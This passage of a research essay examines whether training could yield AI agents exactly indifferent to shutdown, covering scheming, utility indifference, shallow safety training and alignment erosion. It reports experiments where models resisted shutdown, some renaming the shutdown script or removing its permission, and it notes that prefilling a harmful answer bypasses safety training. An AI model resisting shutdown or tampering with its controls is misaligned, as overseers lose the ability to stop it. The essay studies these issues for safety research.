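Sampling more answers during training only slightly increased the variety of correct solutions. In one set of runs, two correct answers were different solutions only 0.4% of the time at the end of training. Training 50% longer raised this to 1.3%, and sampling 50% more answers at each step raised it to 0.8%. A solution that has become rare is seldom sampled, and d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the gradient on its score also approaches zero as its probability does.

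They then stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on these examples with equal weight. With $k$ stored solutions, this adds a term proportional to $1/k - p$ to the update of a solution with probability $p$. The term raises the probability of rare solutions and lowers that of common ones. In the same set of runs, this training raised diversity from 0.4% to 37.6% and the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%.

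Current frontier models also tend to repeat themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in all 1,024 attempts at 128 of the harder network-coloring problems, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. This does not show that equal rewards caused the repetition, because d'Aliberti and colleagues could not test these models before reinforcement learning.

### Models that differ only by chance

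If training doesn't constrain a property, repeated runs should perform similarly on what the loss measures but differ in that property. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

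On ordinary test examples, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On examples where swapping subject and object changes the meaning, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. One such example tests whether a model recognizes that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The training data did little to separate models that used word order from models that relied only on which words appeared, so small random differences had a large effect.

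In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, including image recognition, medical imaging and the prediction of patients' health risks. Models from the same training pipeline performed equally well on standard held-out data but differently on tests designed to resemble real-world use, a problem they called underspecification.

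These studies used much smaller models than today's, and they measure accuracy rather than preferences. The results with equally rewarded answers are closer to current practice. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models reach different solutions, so combining answers from two models covers more solutions than either model alone. But two models can differ in their data and design as well as by chance, so this is weaker evidence of randomness than 100 runs of the same procedure.

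These experiments show that when the training data allow several outcomes, gradient descent doesn't generally settle on the same one every time. They also show that good performance on the training task is poor evidence about a property the task doesn't test. A defender could reply that the disagreement in these experiments is about skills or habits, and that a simpler property might come out the same every time. The experiments can't rule that out.

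### Tokens after the harm is decided

Safety training has a similar blind spot within a single response. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyzes training that minimizes the expected harm of a model's responses, together with a KL penalty. A harm score between 0 and 1 rates each complete response. Let $h_t$ be the expected score given the first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the part of the gradient that comes from position $t$ is the average of

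$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big),$$

where $P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $y_t$ after the tokens before it, and the covariance is over the possible choices of $y_t$. Changing the probability of a token changes expected harm only if the alternatives lead to different amounts of harm.

When two tokens are equally likely, the derivative of expected harm with respect to their log-odds is a quarter of the difference between the expected harm after each. If the expected harm is 0.8 after one token and 0.2 after the other, the derivative is 0.15. If earlier tokens have already determined the harm, so that it is 0.8 after either token, the derivative is zero. So if the first few tokens fully determine the harm score, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

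This could explain why attackers can bypass safety training by writing the first few words of a harmful response themselves. The model then continues from a point where the harm score had not trained it to stop. Young cites Qi and colleagues, who found that safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a response.

The exact result requires a harm score that depends only on the early tokens. If a model that begins a harmful answer can lower its score by stopping and refusing, the later positions have a gradient. Young's more general bound shows that this gradient is small when later tokens explain little of the variation in harm.

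Behavior at a position can change even when the gradient there is zero, because a language model uses the same parameters at every position. For example, learning to refuse at the start of a response can change what the model does later. Young's calculation of where training ends up treats each position's parameters separately, and Young acknowledges that the gradient shows where training applies pressure rather than where behavior changes.

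### Erosion during later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a new task, and the new loss may not reward a safety property the model has already learned. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which fewer than 100 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made language models much more willing to answer harmful requests.

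Safety may depend on only a few directions in parameter space. Springer and colleagues cite a study in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behavior, while removing a random 3% had little effect. A random update in a space with billions of dimensions would hardly change the model along so few directions. But fine-tuning updates are not random, and fine-tuning that avoids the sensitive directions at first may move along them later.

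To see why, take the earlier two-parameter example and suppose that the model's safety behavior is best at $b=0$. Let the new task have the loss

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac12(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}ab + \tfrac12 b^2,$$

and start at $a=b=0$. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $\tfrac{1}{10}a+b$, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only $a$. As $a$ grows, however, the gradient starts to push $b$ down. At small times $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-t^2/20$, and training eventually settles near $b=-0.1$. The new task has its own best value for $b$, which has nothing to do with safety.

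If the safety loss is proportional to $b^2$, it grows as $t^4$ at first, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this form under three conditions. Safety must depend strongly on a small set of directions, the first fine-tuning gradient must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the new loss must bend the path toward them. Such damage would be easy to miss early in training and would then seem sudden.

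They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets ranging from dialogue summaries and grade-school mathematics to risky financial advice and openly harmful answers. Another AI model then rated the harmfulness of their responses to 520 harmful requests. Every dataset made the models more harmful, and some datasets without openly harmful content increased harmfulness about as much as the openly harmful one.

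When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the most damaging datasets generally moved the models further along the safety-sensitive directions. One dataset was an exception, and the pattern did not hold for LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank additions to the weights. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature term because they considered it too computationally demanding. Their experiments support the claim that fine-tuning moves safety behavior as a by-product, but do not establish that curvature is the cause.

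Testing a model before an update may not show how well its safety will survive it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that models with identical outputs can react very differently to the same harmless update, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

A model that firmly refuses harmful requests can keep refusing after some of this movement, but an exactly indifferent agent would lose its exact indifference. In the example, $b$ has moved by only 0.0005 at time 0.1. That would hardly affect a refusal, but if exact indifference required $b=0$, the agent would already have lost it. Even if developers managed to train an agent to exact indifference, they would need something to restore it after each later round of training.

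## Whether a bias toward simple functions fills the gap

According to Premise 2, any pull toward a measure-zero set comes from the loss or the optimizer. But the network's architecture might make such a pull unnecessary. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and far more settings tend to compute a simple function than a complicated one. A randomly initialized network is therefore likely to compute something simple even before training. If exact indifference to shutdown were simple in this sense, an agent might start out indifferent and stay that way.

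### How parameters map to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. Even in a single unit, random parameters produce some functions far more often than others. Suppose the unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from the four input pairs to an output of 0 or 1. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit gives the same output for all four pairs 55% of the time, although only 2 of the 16 functions do that. The function that equals 1 only when both inputs are 1 comes up 1.5% of the time.

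Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same for a small network with seven binary inputs, which has 128 possible inputs and about $3\times10^{38}$ possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The curve that fits these counts implies that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had short descriptions, as expected from a bound of the form

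$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$.

A correlation like this doesn't show that the bias makes trained networks work. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested that by changing the bias. In networks with tanh units, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with each level of bias on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong bias did well and networks with the weaker bias did much worse.

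The number of functions with description length $K$ grows as $2^K$. In the strongly biased networks, the probability of each function fell at about the same rate as $K$ increased, so the two effects canceled and a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. In the most weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that a random network almost always computed a complex one.

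Other design choices also affect the bias toward simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites one study that used special activation functions to bias networks toward complex functions, and another that found transformers so biased toward simplicity that they fail to learn some noisy datasets.

### How much of the bias survives training

Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent picks almost uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how well small image classifiers would do on new images if their weights were drawn at random until they classified every training image correctly. With 30 training images, gradient descent beat random drawing by 21 to 30 percentage points. With 600, the gap was 5 to 14 points, and the randomly drawn networks recognized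 73% to 77% of new handwritten digits, where guessing would get 10%. So the architecture explains much of the accuracy on new images, and the optimizer adds an amount that shrinks as the training data increase. The networks used only weights of +1 and −1, which made the estimate feasible but is unlike ordinary practice.

The starting distribution can also lose its influence during training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier from initial weights of different sizes. With a low learning rate and batches of 128, stochastic gradient descent fit at least 99.5% of the training images every time, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85% for the smallest initial weights to 59% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs left this range almost unchanged. The range was about 4 points with Adam or Muon, and a well-tuned version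 of stochastic gradient descent eliminated it. If a random start made an agent indifferent to shutdown, the training recipe would determine whether it stayed indifferent.

Training can reach a target that the loss favors even if that target occupies a tiny volume of parameter space. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that a random initialization has about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. Training reached that behavior because the loss favored it. Scherlis and Belrose think volume matters mainly for choosing among networks with similarly low loss, and they found that networks that had overfit their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that did well on new data. They doubt that training samples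 networks exactly in proportion to volume, but they endorse a weaker version of this idea in which the volumes of whole regions matter.

### The debate over counting

The main dispute about what volume can prove concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting it. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, but a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, "more" of the models that do well are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. The knife-edge objection to indifference has a similar form if it goes straight from "almost all pairs of values are unequal" to "training will produce unequal values".

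Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions agree with all the examples. Nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost every other problem, yet the network generalized. Networks can represent the bad functions too. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. They conclude that we cannot assign equal probability to every possibility just because we know of no reason to favor one.

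In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that its argument counts functions. He thinks a valid argument has to count parameter settings or algorithms instead, and that such an argument correctly predicts that networks generalize.

For example, suppose that a training set has 50 yes-or-no labels, that 100 more cases lie outside it, and that we write a program by flipping a coin for each bit. A rule that fits the training set and takes 20 bits has probability $2^{-20}$, because only the first 20 flips have to come out right. A lookup table for all 150 cases takes 150 bits, so each table has probability $2^{-150}$. The $2^{100}$ tables that fit the training set have a combined probability of $2^{-50}$, so the rule is about a billion times as likely as all of them together.

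Hubinger concedes that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the real count. Turner regards that as fatal to the counting argument. He thinks the argument provides almost no evidence until someone estimates how much of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for all the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function.

Carlsmith doesn't fully endorse the strict argument either, because the number of options of each kind may be poor evidence about which one was chosen. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't infer much from that about where someone who may love Mexican food had dinner. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is unprincipled and informal. In this version, the wide variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously unless we have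 a good account of why training would avoid it.

Carlsmith also warns against underestimating how strongly training selects. If schemers outnumbered non-schemers by $2^{100}$ to 1 and each gradient step could halve the set of candidate goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds. A hundred halvings would likewise shrink a range of possible differences between continuing and shutting down to about $10^{-30}$ of its width. But training can narrow this range only if the loss depends on the difference, and if premise 3 is right, it never does.

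### What volume says about exact equality

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares these disputes to Bertrand's paradox, which shows that picking a chord of a circle "at random" has no definite meaning until we say how we pick it. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius there, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

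The claim that exact indifference has probability zero is more robust than that in one respect. All three methods, and any other with a continuous distribution of lengths, give probability zero to a chord of *exactly* the same length as the side, but the three give different probabilities to a chord within 1% of that length. Likewise, continuous distributions over the values of continuing and shutting down all give exact equality probability zero, but can give near-equality very different probabilities. A distribution doesn't have to be continuous, however. If training produced an agent with no information about shutdown 30% of the time, exact equality would have a probability of at least 30%. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether the distribution that training actually produces has a spike like this at exact equality.

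In the experiments on simplicity bias, parameter settings count as the same function if they give the same final yes-or-no answers or class labels. The finding that some exact functions occupy a large share of parameter space therefore doesn't by itself establish such a spike. In the single unit above, the output has a 65% probability of not depending on $x_1$, even though $w_1$ has zero probability of being exactly zero. A nonzero $w_1$ still lets $x_1$ change the sum inside the unit, but the change can be too small to alter the output.

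An agent's choices in training could fail to reveal a preference about shutdown in the same way. The agent might make the same choice in every training situation whether or not shutdown was at stake, and so might all agents with nearby parameters. The difference between the values it assigns to being shut down and to staying on would still be a continuous quantity, like the sum inside the unit, and it would affect the agent's choice when resisting shutdown loses it nothing. Simplicity bias can therefore explain exact regularity in an agent's behavior on a limited set of inputs without implying that two of its values are equal.

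### Motivations that earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a framework for judging which motivations an AI is likely to have when training favors several equally. Training strengthens the internal computations that lead to behavior that gets them strengthened. For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and pleasing a reward model, several motivations would do equally well. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something else in the long run and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. A third agent has several narrow drives, such as wanting tests to pass, that together produce the highest-scoring behavior. All three could act identically in training and very differently afterward.

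When two motivations earn equal reward, other influences must determine which one the model learns. Mallen and Shlegeris call these implicit priors. In their rough analogy with Bayesian inference, reward is the evidence, so equal reward leaves the relative odds of the two motivations unchanged from the prior. A KL penalty similarly preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers.

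The listed priors favor different kinds of models. A counting prior favors schemers over reward-seekers because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. A speed prior favors reward-seekers, which can skip the reasoning about why doing well in training serves some further goal. Pretraining on human text also has a large influence on current models. So a defender of indifference can't just appeal to "the prior" and would have to name one that favors exact equality.

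### Applying this to shutdown

Three different agents could earn the same reward in training. The first does not represent shutdown. The second represents it and values shutting down and continuing exactly equally. The third represents it and slightly prefers to continue.

Simplicity and speed may both favor the agent that does not represent shutdown. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that would reproduce an algorithm from the number of parameters that a network uses to run it. Leaving shutdown out saves on both counts, and Carlsmith notes that freeing parameters can raise reward by making room for other things. This would be a loss-favored route to indifference, much like the sparsity discussed earlier. But it works only while knowing about shutdown is useless. Language models learn about shutdown from their training text, and an agent that plans over long periods has practical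 reasons to predict when it will stop. (An agent could also know about shutdown without its values depending on it, which is a different way of not caring.)

Once an agent represents shutdown, simplicity gives no evident reason to favor exact indifference to it. Suppose the agent scores a future by adding $w_1$ for every task finished and $w_2$ for every message sent. In one situation, continuing would add two tasks and one message, so exact indifference requires $2w_1+w_2=0$. In another, continuing would add one task and one message, which requires $w_1+w_2=0$. Only $w_1=w_2=0$ satisfies both, and an agent with those weights doesn't care about its work. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the intuition that the more conditions a function must meet, the less of parameter space produces it. The conditions in that paper are inequalities,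 each of which removes part of the space, whereas an equality between continuous values leaves a region with zero volume.

Rounding weakens this point but doesn't remove it. Carlsmith notes that a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, so exact ties can have positive probability. If 100 weights are each +1 or −1 at random, they sum to exactly zero about 8% of the time. But the agent would usually need another chance tie to stay indifferent each time its prospects changed.

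A defender's best reply is that utility indifference, which gives shutting down the same value as continuing, works in every situation and would take only a few extra lines of code. If training sampled short programs, it would have a small but positive probability of finding this rule.

This reply has two problems. First, an agent that uses one rule to score every future is simpler still, because it needs no special rule for shutdown, and it will generally give different futures different scores. Second, a network has to store the copying rule in continuous weights. A network that multiplies the value of continuing by 1.001 instead of 1 does equally well in training and is hardly more complicated, but it is no longer indifferent. Steven Byrnes, also commenting on the essay, points out that a specification can be short because it leaves a goal blank, in which case chance determines the goal.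 An agent's preference about shutdown could be simple in that sense without being zero.

This argument rests on what simplicity usually means, and nobody has measured the relevant distribution for capable agents. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with a strong bias toward simple functions from 1,000 random starts, and the networks still settled on many different functions. A strong preference for simplicity therefore does not by itself make every run produce the same function.

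To test this directly, researchers would train several hundred small agents from different random starts in an environment where shutdown sometimes happens but preferences about it never affect reward. They would then let each agent give up a little reward to make shutdown more or less likely, and record the most it would give up. Dividing that amount by the change in the chance of shutdown would give an estimate of the difference between the values the agent places on shutting down and on continuing. Using finer increments of reward would tighten the bound on this difference but could never prove that the two values are exactly equal. The researchers would also need to examine the agents' internal activity to find out which agents tracked shutdown at all.

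If simplicity bias works as argued here, the differences should cluster at zero only among agents whose values take no account of shutdown, and should be spread out among the rest. It would be strong evidence against the argument if agents that weighed the consequences of shutdown also clustered at zero, and stayed there when the researchers gave them more to gain from continuing. Repeating the experiment with initial weights drawn from a wider distribution, as Mingard and colleagues did, would then help show whether simplicity bias was the cause, since weakening the bias should shrink the cluster.

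## Whether the loss is silent about exact indifference to shutdown

Premise 3 is that the loss is the same whether or not an agent is exactly indifferent to shutdown, and premise 4 is that the optimizer does not favor indifference either. To test them, we need to know clearly what an indifferent agent has to compute.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong describes the best-known method for making an AI indifferent to shutdown. Armstrong imagines an AI rigged with explosives that a person is ready to set off if it misbehaves. A capable AI would first disable the explosives or stop the person. To remove its reason for doing so, Armstrong changes the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off.

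Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. Let $U_N$ be the agent's utility function for normal operation and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives $U_N$. If someone does, it receives $U_S$ plus a compensating term that depends on its earlier action $a$:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

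Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. The term must then be 10. If it is 9.9, an action that lowers the chance of a press by 0.5 gains the agent 0.05. If it is 10.1, an action that raises the chance by 0.5 gains the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that with the exact term, the agent would not give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press.

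The correct term changes with the agent's prospects. If continuing becomes worth 12 and the term stays at 10, the gap is 2, and the agent gains 1 by lowering the chance of a press by 0.5. The agent therefore has to recompute the term after everything it does or observes.

The point from which expected reward is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a version that gives the agent the reward it would expect once it has reached the situation where shutdown can happen. An agent that could get more reward by avoiding that situation still has a reason to avoid it.

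Weight decay pulls weights toward 0, not toward this moving target of 10 or 12. If a network computed the term by multiplying the value of continuing by some factor $k$, indifference would require $k=1$, but decay would pull $k$ toward 0. As explained earlier, decay would help if the network stored the difference between the two values in a separate weight. But an agent that scores futures by the tasks it finishes uses the same weights to prefer two finished tasks to one and to prefer continuing to stopping. Decay could remove the second preference only by removing the first, which would raise the loss.

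Even an agent that computed the compensating term perfectly would have problems. In one example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, it continues only on heads, when continuing is worth 10. The compensating term also gives it 10 when it shuts down, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. The agent also has no reason to make sure that machines or software it creates will obey shutdown commands, because the term makes up for whatever it loses under $U_S$. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempted repairs and calls the problem open.

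### Four attitudes to shutdown

An agent can leave its shutdown button alone without being exactly indifferent to shutdown, because it may not represent shutdown at all. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which almost certainly does not represent the fact that people can turn it off, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they do.

An agent that does represent shutdown may lack a preference about it either because it is exactly indifferent or because its preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent has no preference between continuing and shutting down, and then continuing gets better by 0.01 while the value of shutting down stays the same. An exactly indifferent agent would now prefer to continue, while an agent with incomplete preferences would still have no preference. *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a proposal to train for incomplete preferences,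 so that agents never give up anything to change when they shut down.

The remaining attitude is a preference for complying. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) contrasts the "finely tuned" reward in utility indifference with obedience, in which the agent always shuts down when a person asks it to. If an agent values complying with a request 5 units more than ignoring it, an extra 0.01 units for continuing doesn't change what it does.

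An agent that obeys shutdown requests may still prevent people from making them. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could steer a conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. They add two conditions. The agent must ensure that the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, and shutting down must not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline. The second condition rules out an agent that makes itself too useful to switch off. They prove that an agent meeting all the conditions has a non-negative expected effect on the person's welfare.

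Only exact indifference is a knife-edge target in the sense of premise 3. All four kinds of agent could leave the button alone in the same test, so that result wouldn't show that an agent is exactly indifferent.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about agents that already have preferences. In the first, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If continuing is worth 10.1 and shutdown is worth 10, the three choices have expected values of 10.05, 10.09 and 10.01, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If the values are reversed, it tries to cause the press. The theorem extends this result to agents that need not maximize expected utility, under six conditions. One is that the agent does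 not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

The second theorem gives the earlier result that a fact-finding agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of 36 pairings. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. An agent with a compensating term violates the last assumption, because the value it places on shutdown depends on what it could have achieved by continuing. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

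Thornley's third theorem concerns patience. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it can either find 50 facts now and then shut down, or spend the first step preventing shutdown and find 101 facts afterward. Thornley shows that it will prevent shutdown, and that a more patient agent would give up even more facts to do so. Designers could train agents to be impatient, but an agent that hardly values later results is not much use for long tasks.

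The theorems connect preferences about shutdown to qualities that developers reward, though they do not show which preferences training produces. Training that makes an agent better at telling good results from slightly worse ones, and more willing to wait for the good ones, also makes it harder for the agent to be indifferent to shutdown in most situations.

### Preferences after a request

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. Once asked, the agent may prefer something different, like the dog that drops its food when told to.

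One reason is that the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 by continuing, but would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, continuing is worth about 9. If an alarmed request raises that chance to 5%, continuing is worth about −40, and the agent would rather shut down. Tampering after a request also goes against people's wishes, so an agent that cares about respecting those wishes would not regard it as equivalent to leaving the button alone. Such an agent would violate one of the conditions of Thornley's theorem.

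Thornley anticipates this kind of response and gives two reasons to doubt that training would make an agent dependably averse to blocking a shutdown button. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn to avoid the methods that designers trained against and still use others, such as misleading arguments, decoy buttons or help from other agents. Its aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore objections, which Thornley has not shown.

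An agent's reason for complying with requests also affects whether it will let people make them. If it complies because requests are informative, it has some reason to allow them, since preventing one would deprive it of information it could use. An agent that complies only because it treats disobeying a request as bad in itself can satisfy that preference by preventing requests. The first kind of agent is safer in this respect, but it depends on accurate beliefs. Carey and Everitt note that agents designed to learn what people want by observing their behavior may ignore instructions if the agents start with inaccurate assumptions or deal with people who are not fully rational.

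Thorstad's reply is a good reason to aim for compliance instead of indifference. It doesn't make exact indifference easier to reach, so it doesn't affect premises 3 and 4.

### When ordinary training opposes indifference

If shutdown never happens in training and nothing the agent does affects it, reward does not depend on the agent's attitude to shutdown. Premise 3 then holds, although training on other things can still change that attitude as a side effect.

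Premise 3 fails when shutdown loses the agent reward and the agent can do something about it. Suppose that finishing a task earns 10 and being shut down earns 0. In each episode, the agent can pay $c$ to raise or lower the chance of shutdown by 0.5, and $c$ is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. The most rewarding policy is to pay for a lower chance whenever $c$ is below 5. An agent that values continuing $\Delta$ more than shutting down pays whenever $c$ is below $0.5\Delta$. Averaging over $c$, its expected reward falls short of the maximum by

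$$\frac{(\Delta-10)^2}{80}.$$

An exactly indifferent agent has $\Delta=0$ and loses 1.25 per episode. Training therefore pushes $\Delta$ toward 10, the reward that shutdown would take away.

The same calculation shows that a designer could make premise 3 false in the other direction by having shutdown also earn 10. An agent that paid to change its chance of shutdown would then gain nothing by it. The shortfall would be $\Delta^2/80$, which is lowest at exact indifference and rises on both sides of it, so exact indifference is loss-favored in this environment, just as the maximum margin is.

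This route requires the designer to set the reward for shutdown at exactly what continuing is worth, and as Soares and colleagues point out, the designer may not know that value in advance. If the designer set the reward at 9.9, training would push $\Delta$ toward 0.1 instead of 0. The environment also has to include opportunities to interfere at arbitrarily low cost. If $c$ were never below 1, any agent with a gap smaller than 2 would leave shutdown alone and earn full reward. The loss would be flat across that range, like the hinge loss once every example is far enough from the line.

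The learning rule can have a similar effect to compensation. Arbital summarizes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on two methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there, while SARSA values it by the action the agent actually takes. Suppose a route leads to a reward of 10, but half the time an operator interrupts the agent on the way and it earns nothing. A SARSA agent values the route at 5, so it would prefer an uninterrupted route worth 8. A Q-learning agent values the first route at 10 and keeps using it, however often it is interrupted.

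Q-learning can produce an agent that does not learn to avoid interruptions, even without extra reward for being interrupted, because it calculates values as if the agent will always get to take its best action. Soares and colleagues prove something similar about their compensated agent, which acts before the button press exactly as if it believed that no press would come. The Q-learning result concerns simple agents that cannot modify themselves or reason about their own design. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions according to the reward that followed. If an interruption reduces that reward, the reduction counts against the actions that led to the interruption, as in SARSA.

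There is some older evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of training in which people's ratings of answers determine the reward, increases resistance to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire-style tests by Perez and colleagues from 2023, in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more of this training. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about what a model would do, and those models are now several generations old.

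### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive of the earlier experiments, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a message warning that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

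The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. With an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time with an explanation that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its tasks, but only 2% of the time with a statement that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

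Thorstad does not find the high initial rates of resistance surprising, because the original prompt gave the models a task and no reason to accept an interruption. Thorstad also notes that the task involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a similar setup. It counts a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down, which is a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues used. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, and in 84% when the prompt warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply. In some of the remaining runs, it tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it.

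The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and that it should keep calling the command. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace this one after its deletion. The same clarified instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown message came after they had submitted their answers.

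These results are good evidence that a conflict between two instructions caused most of the resistance in this setup. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning cited a need to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle Gemini was supposed to solve. Google DeepMind still does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Clarified prompts from Palisade Research, which introduced the original setup, reduced resistance less than DeepMind's did.

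A commenter on the post objected that a model might recognize that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal and still comply because it gives explicit instructions more weight. A co-author replied that the results only require a model to reason this way about the task in front of it, not to have acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. The two explanations predict the same behavior in this experiment, but they could predict different behavior if a model had goals that no instruction had given it.

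The ShutdownMod evaluation of October 2026, described in the first section, covers newer models and more realistic work. Biyani and colleagues gave each model a way to check whether a request came from a trusted operator. Non-compliance varied widely between models. It was at most 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 in every setting, but reached 11.7% for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

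Removing the means of verification raised non-compliance on the command-line tasks from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. Some of this caution is useful, because a sensible preference for complying has to take account of who is asking. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorized shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none.

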